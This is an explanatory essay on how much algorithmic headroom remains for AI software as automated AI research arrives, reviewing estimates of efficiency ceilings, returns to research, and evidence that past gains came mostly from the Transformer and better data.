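# How much unexplored algorithmic headroom exists when AI starts automating research

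## What algorithmic headroom is and how it is measured

Algorithmic headroom is how much AI software could still improve if hardware stayed the same. It includes better algorithms, data and training methods, but not faster chips or larger data centres. It now matters in practice because AI systems are starting to do AI research. The amount of headroom limits how much thousands of automated researchers (AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little or no human help) could improve AI software.

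Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, but automation could make the research workforce far larger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how large. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system produces about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level without becoming more expensive to run, which may not hold. But even a hundredth of that workforce would quickly exhaust a small stock of ideas, so the size of the stock matters a good deal.

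### Software progress and its units

Here, as in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), "software" means basically everything except the hardware: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, techniques for obtaining good data, prompts, and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work as an agent. Software progress is improvement from any of these with hardware held fixed. Many writers call it algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers that name a bit of a misnomer because better data probably accounts for much of the gain.

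Researchers usually measure software progress in compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute, and someone then finds a method that produces an equally good model with 50. The new method has an efficiency gain of two. If the company still uses all 100 units, it gets a model that would have needed 200 under the old method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so here it is 200. Halving the compute needed again would raise it to 400, and a little over three halvings make an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Epoch AI's best guess for the recent pace of efficiency gains is about one OOM a year, with wide error bars.

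That works when two methods aim at the same result. It is harder to compare a trick that adds ten points on a mathematics test with one that adds ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency for this, the compute-equivalent gain: the factor of extra compute that would be needed to match an improvement without using it. The calculation has four steps:

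1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with a given amount of compute, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute plus the improvement.
3. Estimate how much compute a model without the improvement would need to do equally well.
4. Divide that amount by the original amount.

In their toy example, the gain is 5. For real techniques, they relied on other people's published results and could often establish only a lower bound. Toolformer, a small language model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain from the tools was more than 20 on those benchmarks.

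One problem with this unit is that the size of a gain depends on the task, and any estimate of headroom has the same problem. Measured by the same method, the gain from training a model on examples of people following instructions was a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language benchmarks, so a single number cannot describe both.

The size of an algorithmic gain can also depend on training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the Transformer that underlies current language models and the older LSTM. They compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same prediction error on unseen text. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute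 to reach. An improvement whose benefit grows with training compute is called a scale-dependent innovation. Such innovations make the phrase "on fixed hardware" ambiguous, because a developer whose compute never grows will never get the larger gain.

Algorithmic improvements can deliver much less together than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the improvements they studied, they got 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. Estimating headroom by multiplying the expected gains of untried ideas will therefore probably give too high a figure.

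Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes headroom harder to measure. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its compute budget, which looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. This helps developers catch up to existing capabilities, but it requires the larger model to exist already and does not let a developer at the frontier reach higher capabilities with the same compute.

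### The ceiling, overlooked ideas and reachable gains

People who disagree about headroom are often talking about different quantities.

The ceiling is the maximum possible software efficiency. It is easy to locate for some components. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that performs calculations on a chip. A kernel running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Chan and colleagues are sure that AI software as a whole has limits, but call the distance to them uncertain.

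Overlooked ideas are improvements that nobody has found but that someone could find with present knowledge and tools. They may be a small part of the distance to the ceiling, since the rest may depend on theories, data or instruments that do not exist yet.

Reachable gains are the part of the headroom that a given researcher, human or automated, can find and confirm with an acceptable amount of effort, so they depend on who is looking. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly defines a low-hanging apple as whatever is easy for the agent. It cites an experiment from March 2026 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to work on the training of a small language model. Over about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach a standard level of performance by about 11%. Karpathy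 had missed these changes when he tuned the same code himself. The experiment shows that some overlooked gains were within this agent's reach, but it doesn't measure how much more improvement is possible.

In that definition, confirming an improvement matters as much as finding it. Karpathy's agent could test a change in about five minutes on one chip. Changes to the largest models are harder to test. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A researcher may therefore have a correct idea but no affordable way to confirm it.

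Some invented numbers show how far the quantities can come apart. Fields A and B both stand a factor of 1,000 below their ceilings.

| Invented example | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the ceiling | 1,000× | 1,000× |
| Overlooked ideas, combined | 50× | 4× |
| What an automated researcher can find and confirm in a year | 10× | 1.5× |

Field A is young, few people have worked on it, and a test takes minutes. In Field B, thousands of people have tried the obvious ideas, most of the remaining improvement depends on insights nobody has had, and every serious test takes a full training run. An automated researcher would look far more capable in Field A than in Field B. If tests in Field A cost a hundred times as much, the last row would shrink but the other two would not change. A third field could have a ceiling only 10 times present efficiency and still improve more than Field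 B in the first year, provided most of that improvement was easy to find.

Real fields differ this much. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms, not only those in AI, over several decades. For problems with very large datasets, close to half of the algorithm families had almost no efficiency improvement, while around a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year on average.

The rate of discovery has also responded unevenly to AI. METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of public discovery records by a group that evaluates AI systems, found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. For cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosures rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and 15 of the 36 credited AI. METR found no clear acceleration as of August 2026 in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for a chess engine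 and for training a small language model. This difference is not a reliable measure of headroom, because METR also lists heavier spending on vulnerability hunting, secrecy at AI companies and poorer data as possible causes.

### Low-hanging fruit as a claim about order

The phrase "low-hanging fruit" describes the order in which people find ideas. They find the easy ones first, so each later idea takes more effort. Forethought uses the phrase in this sense to explain why AI software research faces diminishing returns. We can't infer from this how many ideas remain, because ideas can get steadily harder to find whether a field is nearly finished or has barely begun.

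It also assumes that researchers can tell, at least roughly, which ideas are easy before trying them, and that the same ideas are easy for everyone. Cunningham and Shetty's model drops both assumptions. A human picker finds apples at every height at the same rate, while a robot picker is cheaper to run but reaches only the lower branches. After each has picked four apples, their trees are in quite different states, because the human has left some low apples behind and the robot has left all the high ones. An algorithm's current efficiency therefore does not show how much an automated researcher could improve it. An agent that arrives after years of purely human work may find many improvements at first and then very few, so running it again does not bring the same gain.

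### Two opposing intuitions

One view is that researchers would already have found any valuable ideas. Epoch AI leans towards this view for innovations that would greatly improve AI without more training compute, and asks, "why haven't we found these innovations already?" The question is hard to dismiss because AI companies compete hard, pay their researchers well, and would save enormous sums from any large efficiency gain. But Epoch AI also suggests that a data centre full of geniuses might find ideas that are too hard for today's researchers.

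The opposing view is that human research covers the space of ideas badly. Known methods can be combined in far more ways than people can test. A method that failed on the hardware of its day may never get another trial, and a dull experiment with a small expected benefit is seldom worth a skilled researcher's time. If so, automated researchers of ordinary ability would find many improvements by running experiments that nobody got round to.

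Karpathy's 20 changes are modest evidence for this second view. An 11% gain is much smaller than a halving of compute, and a field can have a lot of neglected tuning and still be short of large ideas. The argument from competition is most persuasive for ideas whose value can be recognised cheaply, and much less persuasive for those whose value shows only in a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

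Much of the disagreement is about whether research has been held back by a shortage of thought or a shortage of tests. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, relates this to the shape of the search space. If the quality of each possible design is an independent random draw, cleverness doesn't help, and progress depends entirely on how many designs researchers can test. If the space has hidden structure, so that testing one design gives information about others, AI could help a great deal. A random space could contain many overlooked ideas and still offer automated researchers few reachable gains, because they would need the same limited supply of chips as everyone else to test them.

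Public evidence does not yet settle how much headroom remains. METR notes that in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported advancing the frontier on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and trivial spending on compute. If improvements are that easy to find, long-running efficiency records should be falling faster than they are, which METR calls a puzzle. The ease of finding improvements may vary across AI development. Cunningham and Shetty guess that most of the remaining improvements in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a language model, are hard to find because feedback is slow and expensive. They expect more easy improvements in elicitation, which means getting better performance from a finished model through prompts and scaffolding.

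### Returns to research, explosions and takeoff

Returns to software research, written r, connects headroom to forecasts of AI progress. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all effort since the field began) doubles. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

The value r = 1 matters once AI systems do all the research, because better software then also means more or better researchers. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, the added capacity is too small to offset that difficulty, and progress slows. This assumes that nothing else, such as compute for experiments, limits progress.

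In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while hardware stays fixed. Terminology varies in the literature; Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, and call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration". Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

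High returns can start an acceleration, but headroom limits how long it lasts, and r must fall below 1 at some point as software nears its limits. Chan and colleagues take average values from earlier estimates for three subfields of AI and assume they stay constant. They find that software would have to double in quality about 8.5 times, a roughly 360-fold improvement, before progress ran ten times as fast as at the start. If software could improve only 100-fold, the acceleration would end before progress reached that speed.

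## How far software could improve before reaching a limit

Published estimates put the limit far above a 100-fold improvement. In the most detailed one, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden think AI software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a factor of a million to ten quadrillion) after the arrival of the first AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Measured from 2025 software, their estimate is 3 orders of magnitude higher.

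Software can't improve forever, because no program could make a pocket calculator do a top expert's work. Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a milestone to guess where the limit lies. They estimate how much less efficiently the first fully automated researcher would learn than a person does, and then how far learning efficiency could improve beyond the brain's.

### From the first automated researcher to the brain

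The notes to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the version of the paper on the discussion forum LessWrong, give the working in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that make up compute:

1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP. This is an assumption, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest company could manage by the end of the decade.
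3. The finished AI does as much useful research per FLOP as an expert's brain. This is also an assumption.
4. The AI therefore needed 10,000 times as much compute as a person to become equally useful, a gap of 4 OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden call this a toy calculation. Because both the brain's compute and the size of the training run are very uncertain, they widen their estimate of the gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. That estimate also relies on a comparison with the computation a brain does by adulthood, so it isn't an independent check.

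Counting only FLOP may exaggerate the gap. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a 2023 essay, argues that memory traffic matters too. It estimates that a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory while it learns, and that AI chips perform 100 to 1,000 operations for every byte they move. On those figures, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would move 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ bytes, so the gap would be 0 to 3 OOMs. Part of the apparent inefficiency of the software would then be due to the chips.

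The comparison also leaves out evolution. A baby is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a language model's training starts from random numbers. If much of human efficiency comes from that inheritance, developers would have to find an equivalent before their models could learn as efficiently as people do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the genome holds at most about a billion bits of information, so what humans inherit must be compact, but an equivalent could still be very hard to find.

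Forethought's earlier estimates differ partly because they assume a larger training run. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That gave 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 and a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. A month later, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) kept the 5 orders of magnitude and added about 7 for improvements on the brain, for a total of 12, though its summary still gives the older total of 13.

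| Estimate | Assumed training run | Gap to the brain | Beyond the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, February 2025 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 OOMs | 4–12 OOMs | 9–17 OOMs |
| Forethought, March 2025 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 OOMs | about 7 OOMs | about 12 OOMs |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2–6 OOMs | 4–10 OOMs | 6–16 OOMs |

The midpoint of the August range is 11, and the one-OOM difference from March comes entirely from the training run. Oddly, under this method, a company that needed 10³⁰ FLOP to build the same AI would appear to have two more OOMs of headroom than Davidson and Houlden allow, simply because it started from worse software.

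### Improvements on the brain

For the distance beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible gains and guess a range for each.

| Improvement | Range | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000× | 1–5 |
| More relevant data | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
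| Better learning rules | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |

The amount of data has by far the widest range. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model learns). The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, its nearest equivalent to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only 10⁹ in 30 years, about two million times too few by the Chinchilla rule. A much smaller model trained on much more data should then perform as well as the brain with far less compute. Tamay Besiroglu, who did this calculation for the paper, got a saving of 4.5 OOMs.

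The Chinchilla rule describes language models, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different. Counting one piece of data per second is also questionable, since a second of sight and sound contains much more than a fragment of a word. At a thousand pieces per second, the data shortage would be a thousand times smaller, which would reduce the possible saving.

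The other two data gains come from spending more time on relevant material and learning from better material. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, while an AI could study relevant material for all 24, which gives the factor of 3. The true factor may be larger because the expert has also spent time on subjects like poetry and history. People also learn much faster when a gifted teacher has organised the material, and AI systems might eventually prepare better lessons than any human teacher, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

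The remaining gains come from the learning system itself. Signals travel slowly through the brain, each synapse adjusts only to nearby activity, and the brain can't reuse the same connection strengths in different places as a Transformer does. Software doesn't have these constraints, although AI chips have their own, such as slow access to memory. Evolution is also a blind search that can leave poor designs in place, such as the giraffe's nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending near where it began. For differences between people, one estimate is that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth roughly 30 IQ points, so 100 extra points would correspond to a factor of 10. The coordination gain arises because people rely on language, which is slow, while copies of an AI could share their internal states directly.

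Multiplying the low ends gives a factor of about 7,000, or roughly 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and because they may have counted some gains twice. The cut was a judgement. The paper's first version gave the high-end total as 12, and when a commenter in the LessWrong discussion added up the ranges and got 14, Davidson corrected the total but kept the 10.

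Some double counting is very likely. For example, a well-designed lesson is both more relevant and of higher quality, and a learning rule that adjusts the whole network at once is listed under physical constraints but could also count as a better learning rule. Real improvements overlap too. Together, the ones that Gundlach and colleagues measured delivered only about two-thirds of the OOMs that their separate gains would add up to. Two-thirds of 14 OOMs is a little over 9. There is no particular reason to expect such different improvements to overlap to the same degree, but a cut of 4 OOMs is at least not excessive. However, the paper cuts only the high end, and overlap would lower the low end too.

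The supply of data is another concern, because the three data gains account for 8.5 of the 14 OOMs and someone would have to find or make all that material. Another commenter argued that much recent progress came from using up the internet's existing text, and that adding researchers can't repeat this. Davidson agreed that a lack of careful thinking about data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He expects AI systems would have to generate their own data, for example by building virtual environments, and that they are unlikely to find anything as easy to use as the internet. But internet text teaches many practical skills poorly, so purpose-made training material could work much better.

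The most persistent critic in that discussion asked why better learning rules should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 3 million, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed various people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He called the figure for learning rules "especially ungrounded" because it covers every improvement nobody had listed, and he agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the published range. When he reran the paper's simulations with 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement beyond the brain instead of 10, extreme speed-ups became somewhat more likely and the likelihood of moderate ones hardly changed.

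Several of the brain's handicaps on the list are plainly biological, which is a reason to think the brain is well short of the limit. The list is much weaker evidence for an estimate of 10 orders of magnitude over one of 6 or 16.

### More capability or less compute

Developers can use an efficiency gain to train the same AI with less compute or a more capable AI with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden's claim of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement covers only gains in capability at fixed compute. They think the limit on reducing the compute needed for a given capability could be much closer.

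Reducing a 10²⁸ FLOP training run by six orders of magnitude would leave 10²² FLOP, about as much computation as a human brain does in four months. It might be possible to train an expert researcher with that much. Reducing it by sixteen orders of magnitude would leave 10¹² FLOP, about a millisecond of brain activity, which is surely too little.

The claim is that, with training compute fixed at 10²⁸ FLOP, better software could eventually produce an AI that would have needed 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the original software. Nobody can train an AI with the original software at that scale to check. The estimate therefore depends on extrapolating the original software's performance far beyond any real training run, and on each extra order of magnitude of compute remaining as useful as it has been.

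The largest item in the list, Besiroglu's 4.5 OOMs, also fits this definition badly. It is a saving in compute for a model that performs only as well as the brain. A developer could use the saved compute to train a larger, more capable model, but that would take still more data.

### Whether past gains were anything like this large

Davidson and Houlden raise a historical objection to their own estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Even the low end of the estimate would require three times as many orders of magnitude.

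This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, where everyone expects less room for improvement. When a commenter pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high ceiling. The more relevant test, for which he knew of no data, would be to train the best possible model with GPT-2's compute and today's methods, then estimate how much compute the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it.

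Larger estimates of past gains depend on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, or 4.3 OOMs. By their analysis, the gain for a small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring over the same decade. Developers therefore got some of the larger gain only because they kept buying more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against inferring future gains from past ones, and as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion.

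Other technologies have improved more. The same commenter cited the cost of transistors, which fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought this was a great example, but replied that transistors started out much worse relative to biology. As he recalled, the brain still does more computation per unit of energy than the best chips.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects three estimates of past progress in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every six to eight months. At that pace, 11 OOMs would take 18 to 24 years. Davidson and Houlden describe their range as 6 to 16 years of progress, but they use a faster rate of about tenfold a year, which combines hardware and software growth. The past rates are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical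 assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude.

### Other ways to locate the ceiling

All these estimates depend on the brain, and the obvious alternatives don't replace it. Scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and data, usually include an irreducible error that would remain even with unlimited compute and data, because text is partly unpredictable. This error limits how well any model can predict text, but we can't use it to work out how little compute a model would need to come close to that limit, or how capable such a model would be at research.

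Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, is a limit on hardware, since better code doesn't change how much energy an operation uses. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson estimated that it allows about six orders of magnitude more operations per unit of energy than the brain achieves, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count this room under chip technology. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a maximum for software efficiency but lets users choose it instead of estimating it.

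Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions whether there is a single relevant ceiling. The brain-based estimates concern the most that any algorithm could achieve with given resources. Even an optimal neural network may fall far below that, and the available training data may lack information about whole areas of life. Limitations in the AI that began the process could stop progress even earlier. Ord adds that effective compute is an incomplete measure of ability, because even with unlimited compute, current methods might fail at tasks where there is no clean way to score the answers.

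### How hard the gains below the ceiling are to find

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how to achieve it. Even if researchers knew for certain that 11 orders of magnitude of improvement remained, they would still not know which experiment to run next.

Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulations that returns to research fall steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. They admit this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might not fall much until software is within one OOM of the limit, or they might collapse far below it if many of the remaining gains require experiments that nobody has the compute to run. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM, and they could be right even if the ceiling is 16 OOMs away.

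## Where past efficiency gains came from and which ideas held up

Forecasters mostly judge how hard the next improvement will be to find by looking at past progress, which has been fast by almost every published estimate. But much of that progress seems to have come from a few large changes and from better data, and many smaller ideas add less when combined than they do alone.

### Measured rates of software progress

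The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year.

Most later estimates are higher. Researchers have two main ways of making them, and both depend on whatever models companies happened to train.

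The simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and fit a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this method and estimates an efficiency gain of 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that some earlier model already had. Each line may depend on only a handful of models, so one unusual release can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year.

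The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability, compute and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. The calculation went as follows:

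1. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168.
2. With k fixed at that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models.
3. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, the yearly growth of efficiency on a natural-log scale. That is a gain of about sixfold a year.

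The estimated gain depends heavily on k. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4 times a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20 times a year, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. Within two model families, ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon slightly less than threefold. Time horizons have grown faster than rising compute would explain at that rate, and Whitfill and colleagues attributed the rest of the growth to software.

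| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | about 3× | 2–5× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines through similar models | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Lines through similar models | 16–60× | – |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals and others are the spread between different fits, but none is narrow. Even the first row is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× per year for the same study with updated data.

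The choice of target can change the estimated rate of progress as much as the choice of method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated a halving time for image classifiers of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%.

A more serious problem is that companies choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives the example of a company whose algorithms are so good that it can lead the market with a modest dataset, while its rival needs far more data to keep up. An analyst who assumes that both have equally good software will conclude that the extra data made little difference, and will then credit too much of the industry's improvement to the passage of time, which in these models represents better software. The bias reverses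 if the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data.

Some evidence suggests that the bias has exaggerated progress. In controlled experiments, the exponent for the benefit of more data is about 0.37, but the 2024 study's estimate was about 0.04. Whitfill calculates that the study could therefore have overstated the growth rate about ninefold, in which case the true gain would be about 13% a year instead of a tripling. He calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

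Companies may also train their models to do well on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' results on benchmarks that leading companies report and on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps at least as large, which is mildly reassuring.

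In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both studies by Ho and colleagues, gives an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold efficiency gains per year. That range would be hard to narrow much further with public data, but a several-fold gain each year is plausible because quite different approaches point to it. The number of separate ideas behind the gains matters more for headroom than the exact rate.

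### A few large changes

Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs in experiments on models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. After they subtracted the irreducible error, the remaining error scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

Because of that small difference in exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's training compute more than doubles its advantage over the LSTM. The 7.9-fold advantage at the lenient error threshold corresponds to a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the 29-fold advantage to one trained with a few times 10¹⁶. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3-fold and 26-fold.) The paper then extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the compute trend among notable models had reached by 2023, though that year's most capable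 models used more.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is the switch to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured larger models and less data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas and did not test it. The top two changes are both scale-dependent and together account for 88% of the total.

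The obvious objection is that the estimate extrapolates too far. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments in the earlier version stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extended to 10²³, and that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The revised paper extrapolates about one order of magnitude less far, which helps only a little. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the claim that gains were concentrated is more robust than the figure of 3,360. Someone might also find settings that make LSTMs scale better, since few people have looked.

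If the claim is right, we can infer little from a measured rate of progress about how often researchers find new ideas. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute it used. Its software would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with an ordinary Transformer. For Transformers with one later refinement, Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement at 63% a year relative to the LSTM and zero relative to the ordinary Transformer.

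Much of the apparent progress would have disappeared if compute had stayed fixed. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute, but would have risen 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of that 155-fold gain still comes from the Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues show how forecasts would change in an extreme case where training compute limits how much better algorithms can help. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles C. They contrast it with C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone buys more chips, even if a million automated researchers keep improving A. Real progress is surely less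 extreme, but it is hard to tell the two models apart using past data because A and T rose together.

### Better data as a rival explanation

The other main explanation is that developers got better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares Qwen3, a Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their designs and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this to a larger dataset that focused much more on the skills that benchmarks test and included large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 was trained mostly on barely filtered web pages, so it may well be better at answering questions about obscure internet forums.

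Millidge offers this from experience, without detailed evidence, but he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran something close to this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models using different combinations of recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, and public datasets from the same years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

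Multiplying those figures gives 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair. That works out to 1.57 times a year, about half the rate in the best-known estimate. Patel and Han suggest that some of the missing gains appear only at larger scales or in abilities their benchmarks don't test.

The balance might also be different for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its training data carefully, while a large one can benefit even from a lot of mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older web-only dataset, probably because the tests contained little of that material.

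These results fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues better than they first appear to. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the switch to the Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. A reasonable reading is that one change of architecture produced most of the gains in the earlier period and improvements in data produced most of them in the later one, with a modest contribution from everything else.

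*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from public information. Its author guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and its settings, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. He divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code better fitted to the chips and 8 for better data. He guessed these factors to show that his account could fit the total.

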